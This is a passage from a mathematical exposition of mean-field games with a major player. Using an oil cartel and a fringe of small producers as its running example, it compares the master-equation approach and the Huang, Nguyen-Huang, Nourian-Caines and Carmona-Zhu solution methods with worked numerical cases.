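$$\Big(a^0\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0} - L^0(x_0,a^0)\Big) - H^0\Big(x_0,\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0}\Big)$$

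per unit of time. This is never positive, because $H^0$ is the maximum of the expression in brackets. No deviation can therefore earn the cartel more than $V^0$ promises at the start, and the same argument works for a small firm. Cardaliaguet and colleagues also prove that the values in the game with $N$ small players converge to this pair. As for whether a solution exists at all, Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2021), in *Splitting methods and short time existence for the master equations*, prove that one does over short horizons.

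We can also write the equations along a single history of shocks. If $u_t(x) = V(t, X^0_t, x, \mu_t)$ is a small firm's value on that history, then $u$ satisfies an HJB equation, solved backward, and $\mu$ satisfies a Kolmogorov equation, solved forward, as in an ordinary mean-field game. Delarue and Mou couple this version to a second forward-backward system for the cartel. Their HJB equation has an extra noise term because a small firm's value changes whenever news about the cartel arrives. Without that term, a value computed backward would depend on shocks that haven't happened yet.

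### What the fringe expects after a cut

In the example, profits depend on the distribution only through its average $\bar{x}$, and the equations shrink accordingly. A small firm's value is linear in its own output, $V = A\,x + B$, where $A$ and $B$ depend on $t$, $x_0$ and $\bar{x}$. Expanding at rate $a$ costs $a^2/2$, so every firm expands at the rate $A$. Let the cartel now adjust its output deliberately, also at a cost of $(a^0)^2/2$, and let each unit cost it 10 to produce. The pair becomes

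$$\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial t} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V^0}{\partial x_0^2} + \frac12\Big(\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0}\Big)^2 + (120 - x_0 - \bar{x})\,x_0 + A\,\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial \bar{x}} = 0,$$

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial x_0^2} + (90 - x_0 - \bar{x}) + \frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0}\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_0} + A\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial \bar{x}} = 0.$$

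The integral over the distribution has turned into $A$, the rate at which average output grows, times a derivative in $\bar{x}$.

If the cartel never adjusts, the term $\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0}\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_0}$ disappears from the second equation, and the solution is the rule given earlier, $A = (90 - x_0 - \bar{x})\tanh(2-t)$. Small firms then respond to a cut of 10 at the start by expanding 9.6 units a year faster, because they expect the cut to last.

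With that term included, the small firms expand only about 5.2 units a year faster. In a numerical solution of the pair, the cartel's own best rule after such a cut is to expand almost 12 units a year faster than it otherwise would. The small firms know this, so they see the cut as largely temporary. To make them treat it as permanent, the cartel would need some way of binding itself.

### When players interact through output

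In this example, output is a state, so the price at any moment is fixed before the players act. In the oil models where reserves are the state and output is the action, the price depends on the players' current actions. Two fringes with identical reserves can produce different amounts, which leads to different prices. *Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls* (2024) contrasts such models with the first mean-field games, in which players affected one another only through the distribution of their states.

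*Strategic advantages in mean field games with a major player* (Bertucci, Lasry and Lions, 2020) gives a version of the pair of equations that allows for interaction through both states and actions, and mentions an oil cartel facing small producers as an application. Solving such a model also requires finding price and output together at each moment, because each depends on the other.

Let $x$ now stand for a firm's reserves and $q_x$ for its output, so that its reserves fall at the rate $q_x$. As in the one-period market, the price is $p = 100 - q - Q$ and producing $q_x$ costs a firm $20q_x + q_x^2/2$. Selling a barrel today also means not having it later. Write $v_x = \partial V/\partial x$ for the value of one more barrel in the ground to a firm with reserves $x$. The firm maximises

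$$(p - 20 - v_x)\,q_x - \tfrac12 q_x^2,$$

and so produces $q_x = \max(p - 20 - v_x,\ 0)$. The fringe's total output is

$$Q = \int q_x\,\mu(dx).$$

If every firm is producing, then $Q = p - 20 - \bar{v}$, where $\bar{v}$ is the average of $v_x$ across firms. Putting in the price gives

$$Q = \frac{80 - q - \bar{v}}{2}, \qquad p = 60 - \frac{q}{2} + \frac{\bar{v}}{2}.$$

With $\bar{v} = 0$ this is the one-period answer. The future enters as an addition to cost: a fringe that values its reserves at 10 a barrel behaves like one whose costs are 10 higher. For a general linear price $p = \alpha - \beta(q+Q)$ and costs of $\gamma q_x + \kappa q_x^2$, the same steps lead to

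$$Q = \frac{\alpha - \beta q - \gamma - \bar{v}}{2\kappa + \beta}.$$

The average is not enough to determine the price when some firms stop producing. Suppose the cartel produces 30, half the firms value a barrel in the ground at 10, and the other half, with little oil left, value it at 60. The formula gives a price of 62.5, but at that price the second half would have to produce a negative amount, so they shut down. The first half supplies $\tfrac12(p - 30)$, and the price settles at 56.7. The whole distribution of reserves therefore matters, even though it affects the price only through a single number.

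There is at most one such price, because as the price rises, the fringe supplies more and buyers want less. Meynard gives a general condition for the loop among the small players to have exactly one solution. Roughly, when the players' actions change, the marginal cost of acting must on average move in the same direction, by at least a fixed proportion of the change. Demand that falls as the price rises helps meet this condition, since an increase in everyone's output then lowers the price and makes each firm want to produce less.

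### The cartel's place in the loop

The cartel's output is also an action, so it belongs in the loop. The fringe can now respond at once to a change by the cartel, whereas it needs time in the game with output as a state. The one-period market's choice between freezing and steering therefore arises again at every moment.

Meynard considers a natural assumption for a Nash equilibrium: at the moment it acts, the major player doesn't count on the small players changing their actions in response. In the oil example this means freezing the fringe's current output. Let the cartel's barrels cost 10 to produce, and let $v_0 = \partial V^0/\partial x_0$ be the value to the cartel of one more barrel in its own ground. The cartel then chooses $q = (90 - Q - v_0)/2$. Solving this together with the fringe's condition, when all firms are producing, gives

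$$q = \frac{100 + \bar{v} - 2v_0}{3}, \qquad Q = \frac{70 + v_0 - 2\bar{v}}{3}, \qquad p = \frac{130 + v_0 + \bar{v}}{3}.$$

Each side produces less when its own oil is worth more in the ground, and more when its rival's is. The price rises with both values.

A cartel that steers has something more to consider than it did in a single period. If it produces one barrel more, the fringe produces half a barrel less, and that half barrel stays underground to compete with the cartel later. Let $\ell$ be the amount the cartel would lose if every small firm had one more barrel in reserve. In the notation of the master equation,

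$$\ell = -\int D_\mu V^0(y)\,\mu(dy).$$

The steering cartel's best output is then

$$q = 50 + \frac{\bar{v}}{2} - v_0 - \frac{\ell}{2}.$$

Suppose $v_0 = 15$, $\bar{v} = 12$ and $\ell = 8$. A cartel that freezes the fringe produces 27.3 and the price is 52.3, while one that steers produces 37 and the price is 47.5. Steering still leads to more output, as in the one-period market, but the steering cartel would produce 41 if it ignored the barrels it leaves in its rivals' ground. Steering leads to less output than freezing once $\ell$ exceeds the output the cartel would choose under freezing, here 27.3, because displacing a rival's barrel then costs the cartel more later than it gains today.

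In Bertucci and colleagues' version of the pair, the cartel's part of the loop is explicit because the major player's action appears on both sides of the equation that defines it. Meynard notes that, in general, the loop needs further assumptions about the major player's costs to have a solution, but instead treats games in which the major player responds to the small players' actions and its own action doesn't enter their payoffs directly. The oil market with a single price falls outside that class because the cartel's current output helps set the price every firm receives. With linear demand, the three formulas above still solve the loop.

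*Linear Quadratic Mean Field Type Control and Mean Field Games* (2016) imposes a similar consistency condition on resource producers who share a common source of noise but face no major player. Each producer has its own price, and in equilibrium the market price is the expected value of those prices conditional on the shared noise, just as the distribution of states is conditional on that noise.

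In one limiting case, the small players' equation drops out. Bertucci and colleagues let the small players discount the future more and more heavily and show that, over short horizons, their value function shrinks to zero. They suggest this limit for games in which the small players think in days and the large player in years. In the oil example, the fringe would then put no value on oil left in the ground, so $v_x = 0$, and firms with oil left would supply $\max(p-20,\,0)$, as they did in the one-period market. The cartel would still have to track the fringe's reserves, because they determine how long that supply can last. But the fringe's value function would no longer appear in the cartel's equation, so the cartel would face an ordinary optimal control problem.

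## How did Huang solve the linear-quadratic case?

Huang's 2010 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization*, which predates the pair of master equations, assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A player's best action is then a linear function of the states it faces, and the distribution of minor players matters only through averages. Solving the game therefore requires finding a few matrices rather than a function of a whole distribution.

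### The model

The original game runs forever with discounted costs. Huang (2021), in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player*, restates it for a finite horizon. The states follow

$$dX^0 = \big(A_0X^0 + B_0u^0 + F_0X^{(N)}\big)dt + D_0\,dW^0,$$

$$dX^i = \big(A_kX^i + Bu^i + FX^{(N)} + GX^0\big)dt + D\,dW^i,$$

where $u^0$ and $u^i$ are the players' actions, $X^{(N)}$ is the average state of the $N$ minor players, and $k$ is player $i$'s type. The capital letters other than $X$ and $W$ are fixed matrices, and nothing is lost by reading them as single numbers. Through $G$ the major player can push the minor players' states directly.

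Each player pays for missing a target and for acting. Per unit of time, the major player's cost is

$$\big|X^0 - \Gamma_0X^{(N)} - \eta_0\big|^2_{Q_0} + |u^0|^2_{R_0},$$

and a minor player's is

$$\big|X^i - \Gamma_1X^0 - \Gamma_2X^{(N)} - \eta\big|^2_{Q} + |u^i|^2_{R},$$

with $|z|^2_Q$ short for $z^{\mathsf T}Qz$. The targets move: a minor player wants to be in a place that depends on where the major player and the crowd are.

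There are $K$ types of minor player, and each type's share of the population settles at some positive fraction as $N$ grows.

In the solution, the major player needs to observe only its own state, and each minor player needs to observe only its own state and the major player's. Everyone's strategy still depends on the averages, but the players calculate them instead of measuring them.

### A capacity market in Huang's form

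Huang's model isn't about oil, but a small market invented for illustration comes close to fitting it. Let every producer run at full capacity. The cartel's capacity is $x_0$, a small firm's is $x$, and the fringe's average is $m$, so the price is $a - b(x_0 + m)$. Producing $x$ costs the small firm $kx^2/2$, and changing capacity at the rate $u$ costs $u^2/2$. Completing the square in its profit before investment gives

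$$x(a - bx_0 - bm) - \frac{k}{2}x^2 = -\frac{k}{2}\left(x - \frac{a - bx_0 - bm}{k}\right)^2 + \frac{(a - bx_0 - bm)^2}{2k}.$$

The first term on the right is Huang's tracking cost with the sign reversed. Its target is the capacity at which the marginal cost $kx$ equals the price, which is what a price-taking firm would want. The second term depends only on $x_0$ and $m$, which a single firm in a continuum can't influence, so the firm can ignore it without changing its decisions.

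For the cartel, with production cost $k_0x_0^2/2$, the same step gives

$$-\frac{2b+k_0}{2}\left(x_0 - \frac{a-bm}{2b+k_0}\right)^2 + \frac{(a-bm)^2}{2(2b+k_0)}.$$

Here the leftover term is the most the cartel could earn against a fringe of size $m$. The cartel influences $m$ because its capacity affects how much the small firms invest. Without the leftover term, the cartel would aim for the best capacity against whatever fringe it faced, but it wouldn't care how large that fringe was.

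The cartel's objective therefore falls just outside Huang's class, in which the major player's cost is a sum of squares. That assumption guarantees that the major player's control problem has a solution once the behaviour of the average is given. With the leftover term, we have to check separately that a solution exists. It does in the numerical case below, because an extra unit of cartel capacity displaces less than one unit of fringe capacity.

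### Why today's capacities are not enough

Huang found that the cartel generally needs to know more than its own current capacity to decide what to do, and that a small firm needs to know more than its own capacity and the cartel's. In *Mean Field LQG Games with A Major Player*, Nguyen and Huang call this a "lack of sufficient statistics", meaning that the current capacities don't contain all the past information relevant to the decision.

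Suppose each small firm changes its capacity at the rate

$$u = \delta - \alpha x - \beta x_0 - \gamma m.$$

(These Greek letters describe investment, not demand.) Averaging over firms gives $dm/dt = \delta - (\alpha+\gamma)m - \beta x_0$, and therefore

$$m(t) = e^{-(\alpha+\gamma)t}m(0) + \int_0^t e^{-(\alpha+\gamma)(t-s)}\big(\delta - \beta x_0(s)\big)\,ds.$$

The fringe's size today depends on the cartel's whole past, with recent years counting most.

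This example uses the costs and demand of the one-period market, with slopes $b = k = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$. A small firm also pays 20 for each unit and the cartel pays 10, so $a$ becomes 80 in the small firm's formulas and 90 in the cartel's. The discount rate is $\rho = 0.1$ a year. In the equilibrium worked out below, the cartel's capacity settles at 40.5 and the fringe's at 19.8, with a price of 39.8.

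Now suppose a war has held the cartel's capacity at 20 for several years, and that capacity then recovers to 40.5 within weeks. The fringe has meanwhile grown to 25.6, so the price is only 33.9. The cartel should cut capacity at a rate of 2.2 a year, even though 40.5 is the level it would normally want to keep. A small firm with a capacity of 19.8 should shrink at a rate of 2.1 a year. Neither could work this out from its own capacity and the cartel's alone.

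### Guess, solve and compare

Huang's remedy is to add the missing information as an extra state. With one type of minor player, call it $Z$ and suppose that it follows

$$dZ = \big(\bar A Z + \bar G X^0 + \bar h\big)dt.$$

The process $Z$ stands in for the minor players' average. Anyone who knew $\bar A$, $\bar G$ and $\bar h$ could compute $Z$ from the major player's path, but nobody knows them in advance. With $K$ types of minor player, each type needs its own average. A fringe of shale wells and a fringe of offshore platforms, for example, may have the same capacity today but respond to the cartel at quite different speeds.

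Replacing $X^{(N)}$ with $Z$ reduces the game to one between the major player and one representative minor player. The steps are as follows.

1. Guess $\bar A$, $\bar G$ and $\bar h$.
2. Solve the major player's problem, with states $X^0$ and $Z$. The representative minor player doesn't appear in it.
3. Put the major player's optimal rule into the minor player's problem, with states $X^i$, $X^0$ and $Z$, and solve that.
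4. Average the minor players' optimal behaviour and check that it reproduces the guess.

Steps 2 and 3 are standard control problems. The major player's value function is quadratic, and the matrix $P_0$ of its second-order coefficients satisfies a Riccati equation,

$$\rho P_0 = \dot P_0 + P_0\mathbb A_0 + \mathbb A_0^{\mathsf T}P_0 - P_0\mathbb B_0R_0^{-1}\mathbb B_0^{\mathsf T}P_0 + \mathbb Q_0, \qquad \mathbb A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} A_0 & F_0\\ \bar G & \bar A\end{pmatrix}.$$

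The matrix $\mathbb B_0$ is $B_0$ with a zero block below it, and $\mathbb Q_0$ collects the weights of the tracking cost. The bottom row of $\mathbb A_0$ contains the guessed behaviour of the minor players. When the major player considers a different action, it takes into account the effect on $X^0$ and, through $\bar G$, on $Z$. Huang's major player can therefore influence the minor players, but only as far as the rule they follow allows.

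A minor player has a Riccati equation of its own. If its solution $P$ has first-row blocks $P_{11}$, $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$, the minor player's best action is

$$u^i = -R^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}\big(P_{11}X^i + P_{12}X^0 + P_{13}Z + s_1\big),$$

where $s_1$ comes from a linear equation. Substituting this into the minor players' dynamics and averaging gives the consistency condition in step 4:

$$\bar A = A + F - BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}(P_{11}+P_{13}), \qquad \bar G = G - BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P_{12}, \qquad \bar h = -BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}s_1.$$

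Huang calls the method Nash certainty equivalence. In control engineering, certainty equivalence means replacing an uncertain quantity with an estimate and acting as if the estimate were exact. Here the players do this with the population average, and their Nash equilibrium behaviour must produce the average they estimated.

In the capacity market, everything reduces to five equations. Let the cartel change its capacity at the rate $u_0 = \delta_0 - \alpha_0x_0 - \gamma_0m$. Matching coefficients in the small firm's problem gives

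$$\alpha^2 + \rho\alpha = k, \qquad \beta(\rho+\alpha+\gamma+\alpha_0) = b, \qquad \gamma(\rho+2\alpha+\gamma) + \beta\gamma_0 = b,$$

and in the cartel's

$$\alpha_0^2 + \rho\alpha_0 + 2\beta\gamma_0 = 2b + k_0, \qquad \gamma_0(\rho+\alpha_0+\alpha+\gamma) = b + \frac{\beta\gamma_0^2}{\rho+2\alpha+2\gamma}.$$

The second equation implies that the small firms react less to the cartel (a smaller $\beta$) when the cartel returns to its usual capacity faster (a larger $\alpha_0$).

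To see the loop at work, guess first that the fringe's average pays no attention to the cartel, so that $\bar G = 0$. The cartel works out its best rule against this guess, and a small firm works out its own best rule against both. The small firm's rule has $\beta = 0.414$, so the guess was wrong. Starting again with the new values gives $\beta = 0.369$, and after another round or two it settles at 0.374. The equilibrium rules are

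$$u = 41.1 - 0.95x - 0.37x_0 - 0.36m, \qquad u_0 = 58.5 - 1.26x_0 - 0.38m.$$

In general, such a loop may not lead to a solution. Huang proves that over a finite horizon the equations have at most one. Eliminating $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ leaves a system of differential equations with known values at the final date, and only one solution can match those values. But when the system is solved backward from that date, the solution can grow without bound before it reaches the present, and in that case the method yields no equilibrium. Huang also shows that the solution, when it exists, agrees with that of the master equations. Over an infinite horizon the Riccati equations become algebraic, like the five above, and can have several roots. The values given here belong to a root that keeps both capacities stable.

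### Where the cartel settles

The cartel's long-run capacity depends on the leftover term. Take the small firms' investment rule as given and let $\nu$ be the value to the cartel of one more unit of fringe capacity. That unit lowers the cartel's revenue by $bx_0$ a year, and the fringe works it off at the rate $\alpha+\gamma$. When everything is at rest,

$$\rho\nu = -bx_0 - (\alpha+\gamma)\nu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nu = -\frac{bx_0}{\rho+\alpha+\gamma}.$$

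A unit of the cartel's own capacity changes its current profit by $a - (2b+k_0)x_0 - bm$ a year. It also slows the fringe's expansion by $\beta$ a year, which is worth $-\beta\nu$. At rest the cartel isn't investing, so one more unit of capacity must be worth nothing to it:

$$a - (2b+k_0)x_0 - bm + \frac{b\beta x_0}{\rho+\alpha+\gamma} = 0.$$

Without the last term, this is the condition for a cartel that treats the fringe as fixed. The last term is the cartel's gain from discouraging rivals. If the cartel adds a unit of capacity and keeps it, the fringe shrinks gradually, by a discounted average of $\beta/(\rho+\alpha+\gamma)$ units. The price recovers by $b$ times that amount, which the cartel gains on each of the $x_0$ units it sells.

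In the example, the fringe cuts its output by 0.26 units for each unit the cartel adds. One more unit from the cartel therefore lowers the price by 0.74 on average, compared with 1 if the fringe never responded and 0.5 in the one-period market with a steering cartel. The small firms stop investing when $m = (80 - x_0)/2$, as in the one-period market, and the two conditions together give $x_0 = 40.5$.

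| | Cartel capacity | Fringe capacity | Price | Cartel profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, or leftover term dropped | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 1,111 |
| Huang's equilibrium | 40.5 | 19.8 | 39.8 | 1,205 |
| Fringe expects every change to last | 48.3 | 15.8 | 35.8 | 1,249 |
| One-period steering | 50 | 15 | 35 | 1,250 |

The equilibrium lies about midway between freezing and steering. Impatience explains very little of the shortfall from 50. The cartel does discount the future, and the fringe takes time to respond, but the cartel's capacity rises only to 40.8 as everyone's discount rate falls towards zero.

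Most of the shortfall arises because the small firms expect the cartel to undo the change soon, as after the cut of 10 in the earlier game. In the table's third case, the small firms wrongly expect every change to last, and the cartel expands almost to the one-period steering level. A cartel could profit from that belief, but under its equilibrium rule it would keep proving the belief wrong.

### Back to a finite number of firms

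The last step is to give these strategies to $N$ actual firms, whose true average differs from the calculated $Z$. In the capacity market, if each small firm's capacity has independent disturbances of strength 10, the gap between the true average and $Z$ has a long-run standard deviation of 0.73 with a hundred firms and 0.07 with ten thousand. The cartel's disturbances don't widen the gap, because the players compute $Z$ from the cartel's path.

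Huang proves that the strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error vanishes as $N$ grows. Nguyen and Huang give the rate for a closely related model in *Mean Field LQG Games with Mass Behavior Responsive to A Major Player*. The mean squared gap between the assumed and the actual average is of order $1/N$, and any player's gain from deviating is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. Quadrupling the number of firms halves this bound on the gain. Their result allows a deviating player to use everyone's states, so it covers a small firm that finds out what all its rivals are doing.

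### A continuum of types

Huang's extra state holds one average for each type of minor player. Oil wells differ in depth, cost and rate of decline, and a model that lets any of these vary continuously across wells would need infinitely many averages.

In 2011 Nguyen and Huang found a way round this by describing the average through its causes. Since only the major player's noise survives in the limit, they look for an average of the form

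$$z(t) = \int_0^t \theta(t,s)\,dW^0_s + \psi(t)\,X^0_0 + \phi(t),$$

where $\theta$, $\psi$ and $\phi$ are ordinary functions with nothing random in them. The kernel $\theta(t,s)$ is the effect at time $t$ of a disturbance that hit the major player at time $s$.

Huang's equilibrium in the capacity market has such a kernel too. A disturbance that adds 10 to the cartel's capacity has no immediate effect on the fringe. It lowers the fringe's average by about 1.1 after roughly ten months, and then the effect fades.

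With the average in this form, each player faces a control problem whose coefficients are random but don't depend on its own actions. Averaging the solutions over all the types gives new functions $\theta$, $\psi$ and $\phi$, and consistency requires them to equal the old ones. Nguyen and Huang prove that exactly one solution exists if the maps from old functions to new ones shrink distances. This condition is sufficient but can be demanding, since it tends to fail when the horizon is long or the players react strongly to one another. The error in the approximate equilibrium also has an extra part that measures how far the mix of types among the $N$ actual firms is from the assumed continuum.

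To make this work, they removed the term $GX^0$ from the minor players' dynamics, so the major player could no longer push their states directly. A cartel does this if, say, its own drilling ties up rigs that the small firms need. Their paper on responsive mass behaviour put the term back. If the major player changes its action, its state changes by $\delta x_0$, and the average changes by a $\delta z$ that follows

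$$d\,\delta z = \Big(\big(A - BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P + F\big)\,\delta z + G\,\delta x_0\Big)dt.$$

The major player's plan is optimal if no change to the plan lowers the player's cost, after accounting for $\delta z$. Nguyen and Huang call these calculations anticipative. They considered only one type of minor player and a finite horizon, and again needed the maps to shrink distances.

In the capacity market, the cartel affects its rivals only through the price, so $G = 0$. The change in the average, $\delta z$, starts at zero, and with $G = 0$ the formula keeps it there. The cartel therefore concludes that it can't influence the fringe at all. Over most of a long horizon it would stay close to the freezing capacity of 33.3, whereas Huang's original method gives 40.5 for the same market.

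In Huang's solution, the small firms respond to the cartel's capacity, whatever caused it, while in Nguyen and Huang's they respond to the disturbances that have hit the cartel, so they don't react if it expands deliberately. Both solutions can be equilibria, because in each one every player's strategy is a best response to the others', given what the small firms are assumed to respond to. Huang's assumption looks more realistic for oil, since outsiders can estimate how much a cartel is able to pump but often can't tell how much of a change was accidental and how much was policy.

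### Beyond straight lines

A linear-quadratic oil market is odd in that capacity can become negative, a firm can dismantle a well as easily as it drills one, and demand is a straight line at every price. *ε-Nash Mean Field Game Theory for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Nourian and Caines, 2012) replaces the matrices with general functions and lets each player choose its action from a restricted set, so investment could, for example, be limited to values between zero and some maximum.

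The players must then follow the whole distribution instead of an average. Nourian and Caines describe the limit with four linked equations. Two are HJB equations with random solutions, one for the major player and one for a representative minor player. The other two run forward in time and give the major player's state and the distribution of the minor players. Nourian and Caines prove by a fixed-point argument that the system has exactly one solution.

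Nourian and Caines's proof requires the dynamics and running costs to be bounded functions, and noise to act on every state in every direction. Linear dynamics and quadratic costs aren't bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly include the linear-quadratic model it generalises, although Nourian and Caines recover Nguyen and Huang's equations for identical minor players as a special case. An oil model could meet the boundedness requirement with little loss of realism by capping capacity and price.

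For finitely many players, Nourian and Caines prove a narrower result. The strategies form an approximate equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, only when the major player affects the minor players through their costs and not through their dynamics. A cartel meets this condition if it affects its rivals only through the price, but not if it competes with them for rigs. As in Nguyen and Huang's first model, the major player solves its own problem against a random path for the minor players that stays the same when the major player deviates. Carmona and Zhu criticised this treatment two years later.

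## What did Carmona and Zhu change, and do the solutions agree?

Carmona and Zhu object that the earlier schemes treat the major player as if it were small. Nourian and Caines, like Nguyen and Huang in their first model, hold the minor players' path fixed when the major player deviates, which is right only for a player whose own weight in the distribution shrinks to zero. Bensoussan, Chau and Yam had already made this distinction in 2013, but they made the large player a leader that commits to its plan first, while Carmona and Zhu keep Nash equilibrium as the solution concept.

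### One game, two copies of the market

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fix a random path $\mu_t$ for the distribution, which may depend only on the major player's noise up to time $t$.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium between the major player and one representative minor player.
3. Require that $\mu_t = \mathcal L(X_t\mid\mathcal F^0_t)$, the conditional distribution of the minor player's state in that equilibrium.

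The game in step 2 has four state equations, although it has only two players:

$$dX^0_t = b_0\big(t, X^0_t, \mathcal L(X_t\mid\mathcal F^0_t), u^0_t\big)dt + \sigma_0\,dW^0_t,$$

$$dX_t = b\big(t, X_t, \mathcal L(X_t\mid\mathcal F^0_t), X^0_t, u_t\big)dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

$$d\check X^0_t = b_0\big(t, \check X^0_t, \mu_t, u^0_t\big)dt + \sigma_0\,dW^0_t,$$

$$d\check X_t = b\big(t, \check X_t, \mu_t, \check X^0_t, u_t\big)dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

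The first two are conditional McKean-Vlasov equations, meaning that their coefficients contain the conditional distribution of the process they describe. The major player's cost depends on this pair. Changing $u^0$ changes $X^0$, which in turn changes $X$ and its conditional distribution. The minor player's cost depends on the other pair, where $\mu_t$ stays fixed from step 1. The minor player therefore solves an ordinary control problem with some random coefficients that it can't influence.

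The second pair is there because the representative minor player has two roles. In the first pair it stands for the whole crowd, so a change in $u$ shifts the entire distribution, which no single firm can do. If the minor player chose $u$ to minimise a cost based on the first pair, it would act like a second cartel made up of the whole fringe, which is the fault that Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona found in the representative firm. Once step 3 holds, the two pairs of states coincide.

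### A price for every state

To solve the game, Carmona and Zhu use the stochastic maximum principle. It assigns each state a price, the expected future cost of having one more unit of it, and the player then weighs the cost of acting now against that price. With $f_0$ for the major player's running cost, define the Hamiltonian

$$H_0 = p_0\,b_0(t,x_0,\mu,u^0) + p\,b(t,x,\mu,x_0,u) + f_0(t,x_0,\mu,u^0).$$

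(Noise of constant strength adds nothing that affects the choice.) At each moment, the major player picks the $u^0$ that minimises $H_0$. The prices follow

$$dP^0_t = -\partial_{x_0}H_0\,dt + \text{noise},$$

$$dP_t = -\Big(\partial_x H_0 + \tilde{\mathbb E}\big[D_\mu \tilde H_0(X_t)\mid\mathcal F^0_t\big]\Big)dt + \text{noise}.$$

$P^0$ is the marginal value to the major player of its own state, and $P$ is the marginal value to it of the minor players' states. The term with $D_\mu$, the derivative with respect to a distribution, appears because changing the minor players' states also changes the distribution that everyone responds to. The tildes mark a second minor player, independent of the first given the major player's noise.

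The minor player has a price $Y$ for its own state, with

$$H = y\,b(t,x,\mu,x_0,u) + f(t,x,\mu,x_0,u), \qquad dY_t = -\partial_x H\,dt + \text{noise}.$$

It has no $D_\mu$ term, since one small firm doesn't move the distribution.

The equations for the states run forward from known initial values, and those for the prices run backward from known values at the final date. Each set contains the other's unknowns, so together they form a forward-backward system.

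Carmona and Zhu leave open whether the system has a solution in general, and solve it only for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. There, averaging over the minor players' own noise leaves linear equations for two states, $X^0$ and the average $\bar X$, and three prices. They guess that the prices are linear in the states, which again leads to a Riccati equation, and give a condition on its coefficients under which the solution, computed backward from the final time, stays finite all the way to the start.

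### Competing for drilling rigs

To show that their change matters, Carmona and Zhu compare the two schemes in a game with dynamics

$$dX^0 = (a X^{(N)} + b u^0)\,dt + D_0\,dW^0, \qquad dX^i = c X^0\,dt + D\,dW^i,$$

where $X^{(N)}$ is the minor players' average. The major player minimises the expected value of $\int_0^T \big(q (X^0)^2 + (u^0)^2\big)dt$. A minor player pays $(u^i)^2$ for acting and gains nothing by it, so it does nothing. Only the major player's problem is left.

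In the limit, their scheme gives

$$dX^0 = \Big(a\bar X - \frac{b^2}{2}\bar P^0\Big)dt + D_0\,dW^0, \qquad d\bar X = cX^0\,dt,$$

$$d\bar P^0 = -(2qX^0 + c\bar P)\,dt + \text{noise}, \qquad d\bar P = -a\bar P^0\,dt + \text{noise},$$

with bars for averages given the major player's noise. If the major player holds the distribution fixed, the equation for its price becomes

$$dY^0 = -2qX^0\,dt + \text{noise},$$

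and $Y^0$ replaces $\bar P^0$ in the first equation. The whole difference is the term $c\bar P$. The major player's state pushes the minor players' states at the rate $c$, and each unit of that push costs it $\bar P$.

We can read this abstract example as a market where the cartel and the fringe compete for drilling rigs. Let $X^0$ be the amount by which the cartel's capacity exceeds its target, and $X^i$ the same for firm $i$. Set $b = q = 1$ and $a = c = -1$, so that extra capacity on either side ties up rigs and slows the other side's expansion. Suppose the cartel starts 10 above its target, the fringe starts on target, the horizon is two years and there is no randomness.

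| | Cartel's initial rate of cutting | Excess after one year | Excess after two years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe's path held fixed | 12.6 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 183.7 |
| Fringe's path responds | 17.4 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 174.2 |

The cartel's excess shrinks the fringe, and this frees rigs that push the cartel's capacity up again. In both rows, the excess grows back in the second year, when the cartel has little time left to benefit from further cuts. A cartel that foresees how its excess affects the fringe cuts more at the start. If it instead treats the fringe's path as fixed, it expects the same rigs to become available whatever it does, and it could lower its cost by about 5% by changing its plan.

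Carmona and Zhu also solve the game with $N$ minor players exactly. In that game, the major player's adjoint variable for each firm's state is of order $1/N$, but the sum over all $N$ firms converges to $\bar P$. The finite game's equilibrium therefore approaches their solution rather than the one with a fixed path.

Carmona and Zhu attribute the fixed-path calculation to Nourian and Caines and to Nguyen and Huang's paper on responsive mass behaviour. The attribution to Nguyen and Huang looks wrong, because their paper corrects for the change $\delta z$ in the minor players' average. In this game that change follows $d\,\delta z = c\,\delta x_0\,dt$, so the correction restores the missing term. The example does not contradict Nourian and Caines's theorem on approximate equilibria, which excludes games where the major player enters the minor players' dynamics.

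The two schemes agree if $c$, the large player's direct effect on the small ones, is zero. This is the case for an oil cartel that affects its rivals only through the price.

### Independent, given the cartel's history

The example has a formula for every $N$, but for the general case Carmona and Zhu need to show that the limiting game describes a market with many firms. The classical tool is propagation of chaos, a result about interacting particles. Particles that start out independent stay nearly independent if each one is affected only by the average of many others.

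With a major player, the independence result for the small firms fails, because they all respond to the cartel's shocks. Carmona and Zhu prove a conditional version, in which the firms become independent given the history of the cartel's noise.

The proof compares two systems driven by the same noise. In one, the $N$ firms respond to their actual distribution. In the other, each responds to the conditional distribution from the limit. The systems drift apart only because $N$ random draws don't reproduce a distribution exactly, and smooth dynamics keep that error from growing too fast. If each minor player's state has $d$ components, the result is

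$$\max_{0\le i\le N}\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{0\le t\le T}|X^{i,N}_t - X^i_t|^2\Big] \le C N^{-2/(d+4)}.$$

The maximum includes $i=0$, the major player.

The approximate equilibrium follows from comparing the major player's costs in the limiting game with its costs in the game with $N$ firms. Let $\hat J^0$ be its cost in the limiting game when it follows its prescribed strategy, and $\tilde J^0$ its cost there under some other strategy. Each cost is computed with the distribution that the strategy produces. By the bound above, the corresponding costs with $N$ firms are close to these two numbers. Since the prescribed strategy is optimal in the limit, $\hat J^0 \le \tilde J^0$, so the major player can gain at most the sum of the two approximation errors by deviating.

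If the limiting problem had held the distribution fixed, the argument would fail at the inequality, because it would compare costs along a path of the distribution that a real deviation by the large player changes. In the rig market, the cartel would still gain 5% by deviating, even with a million firms.

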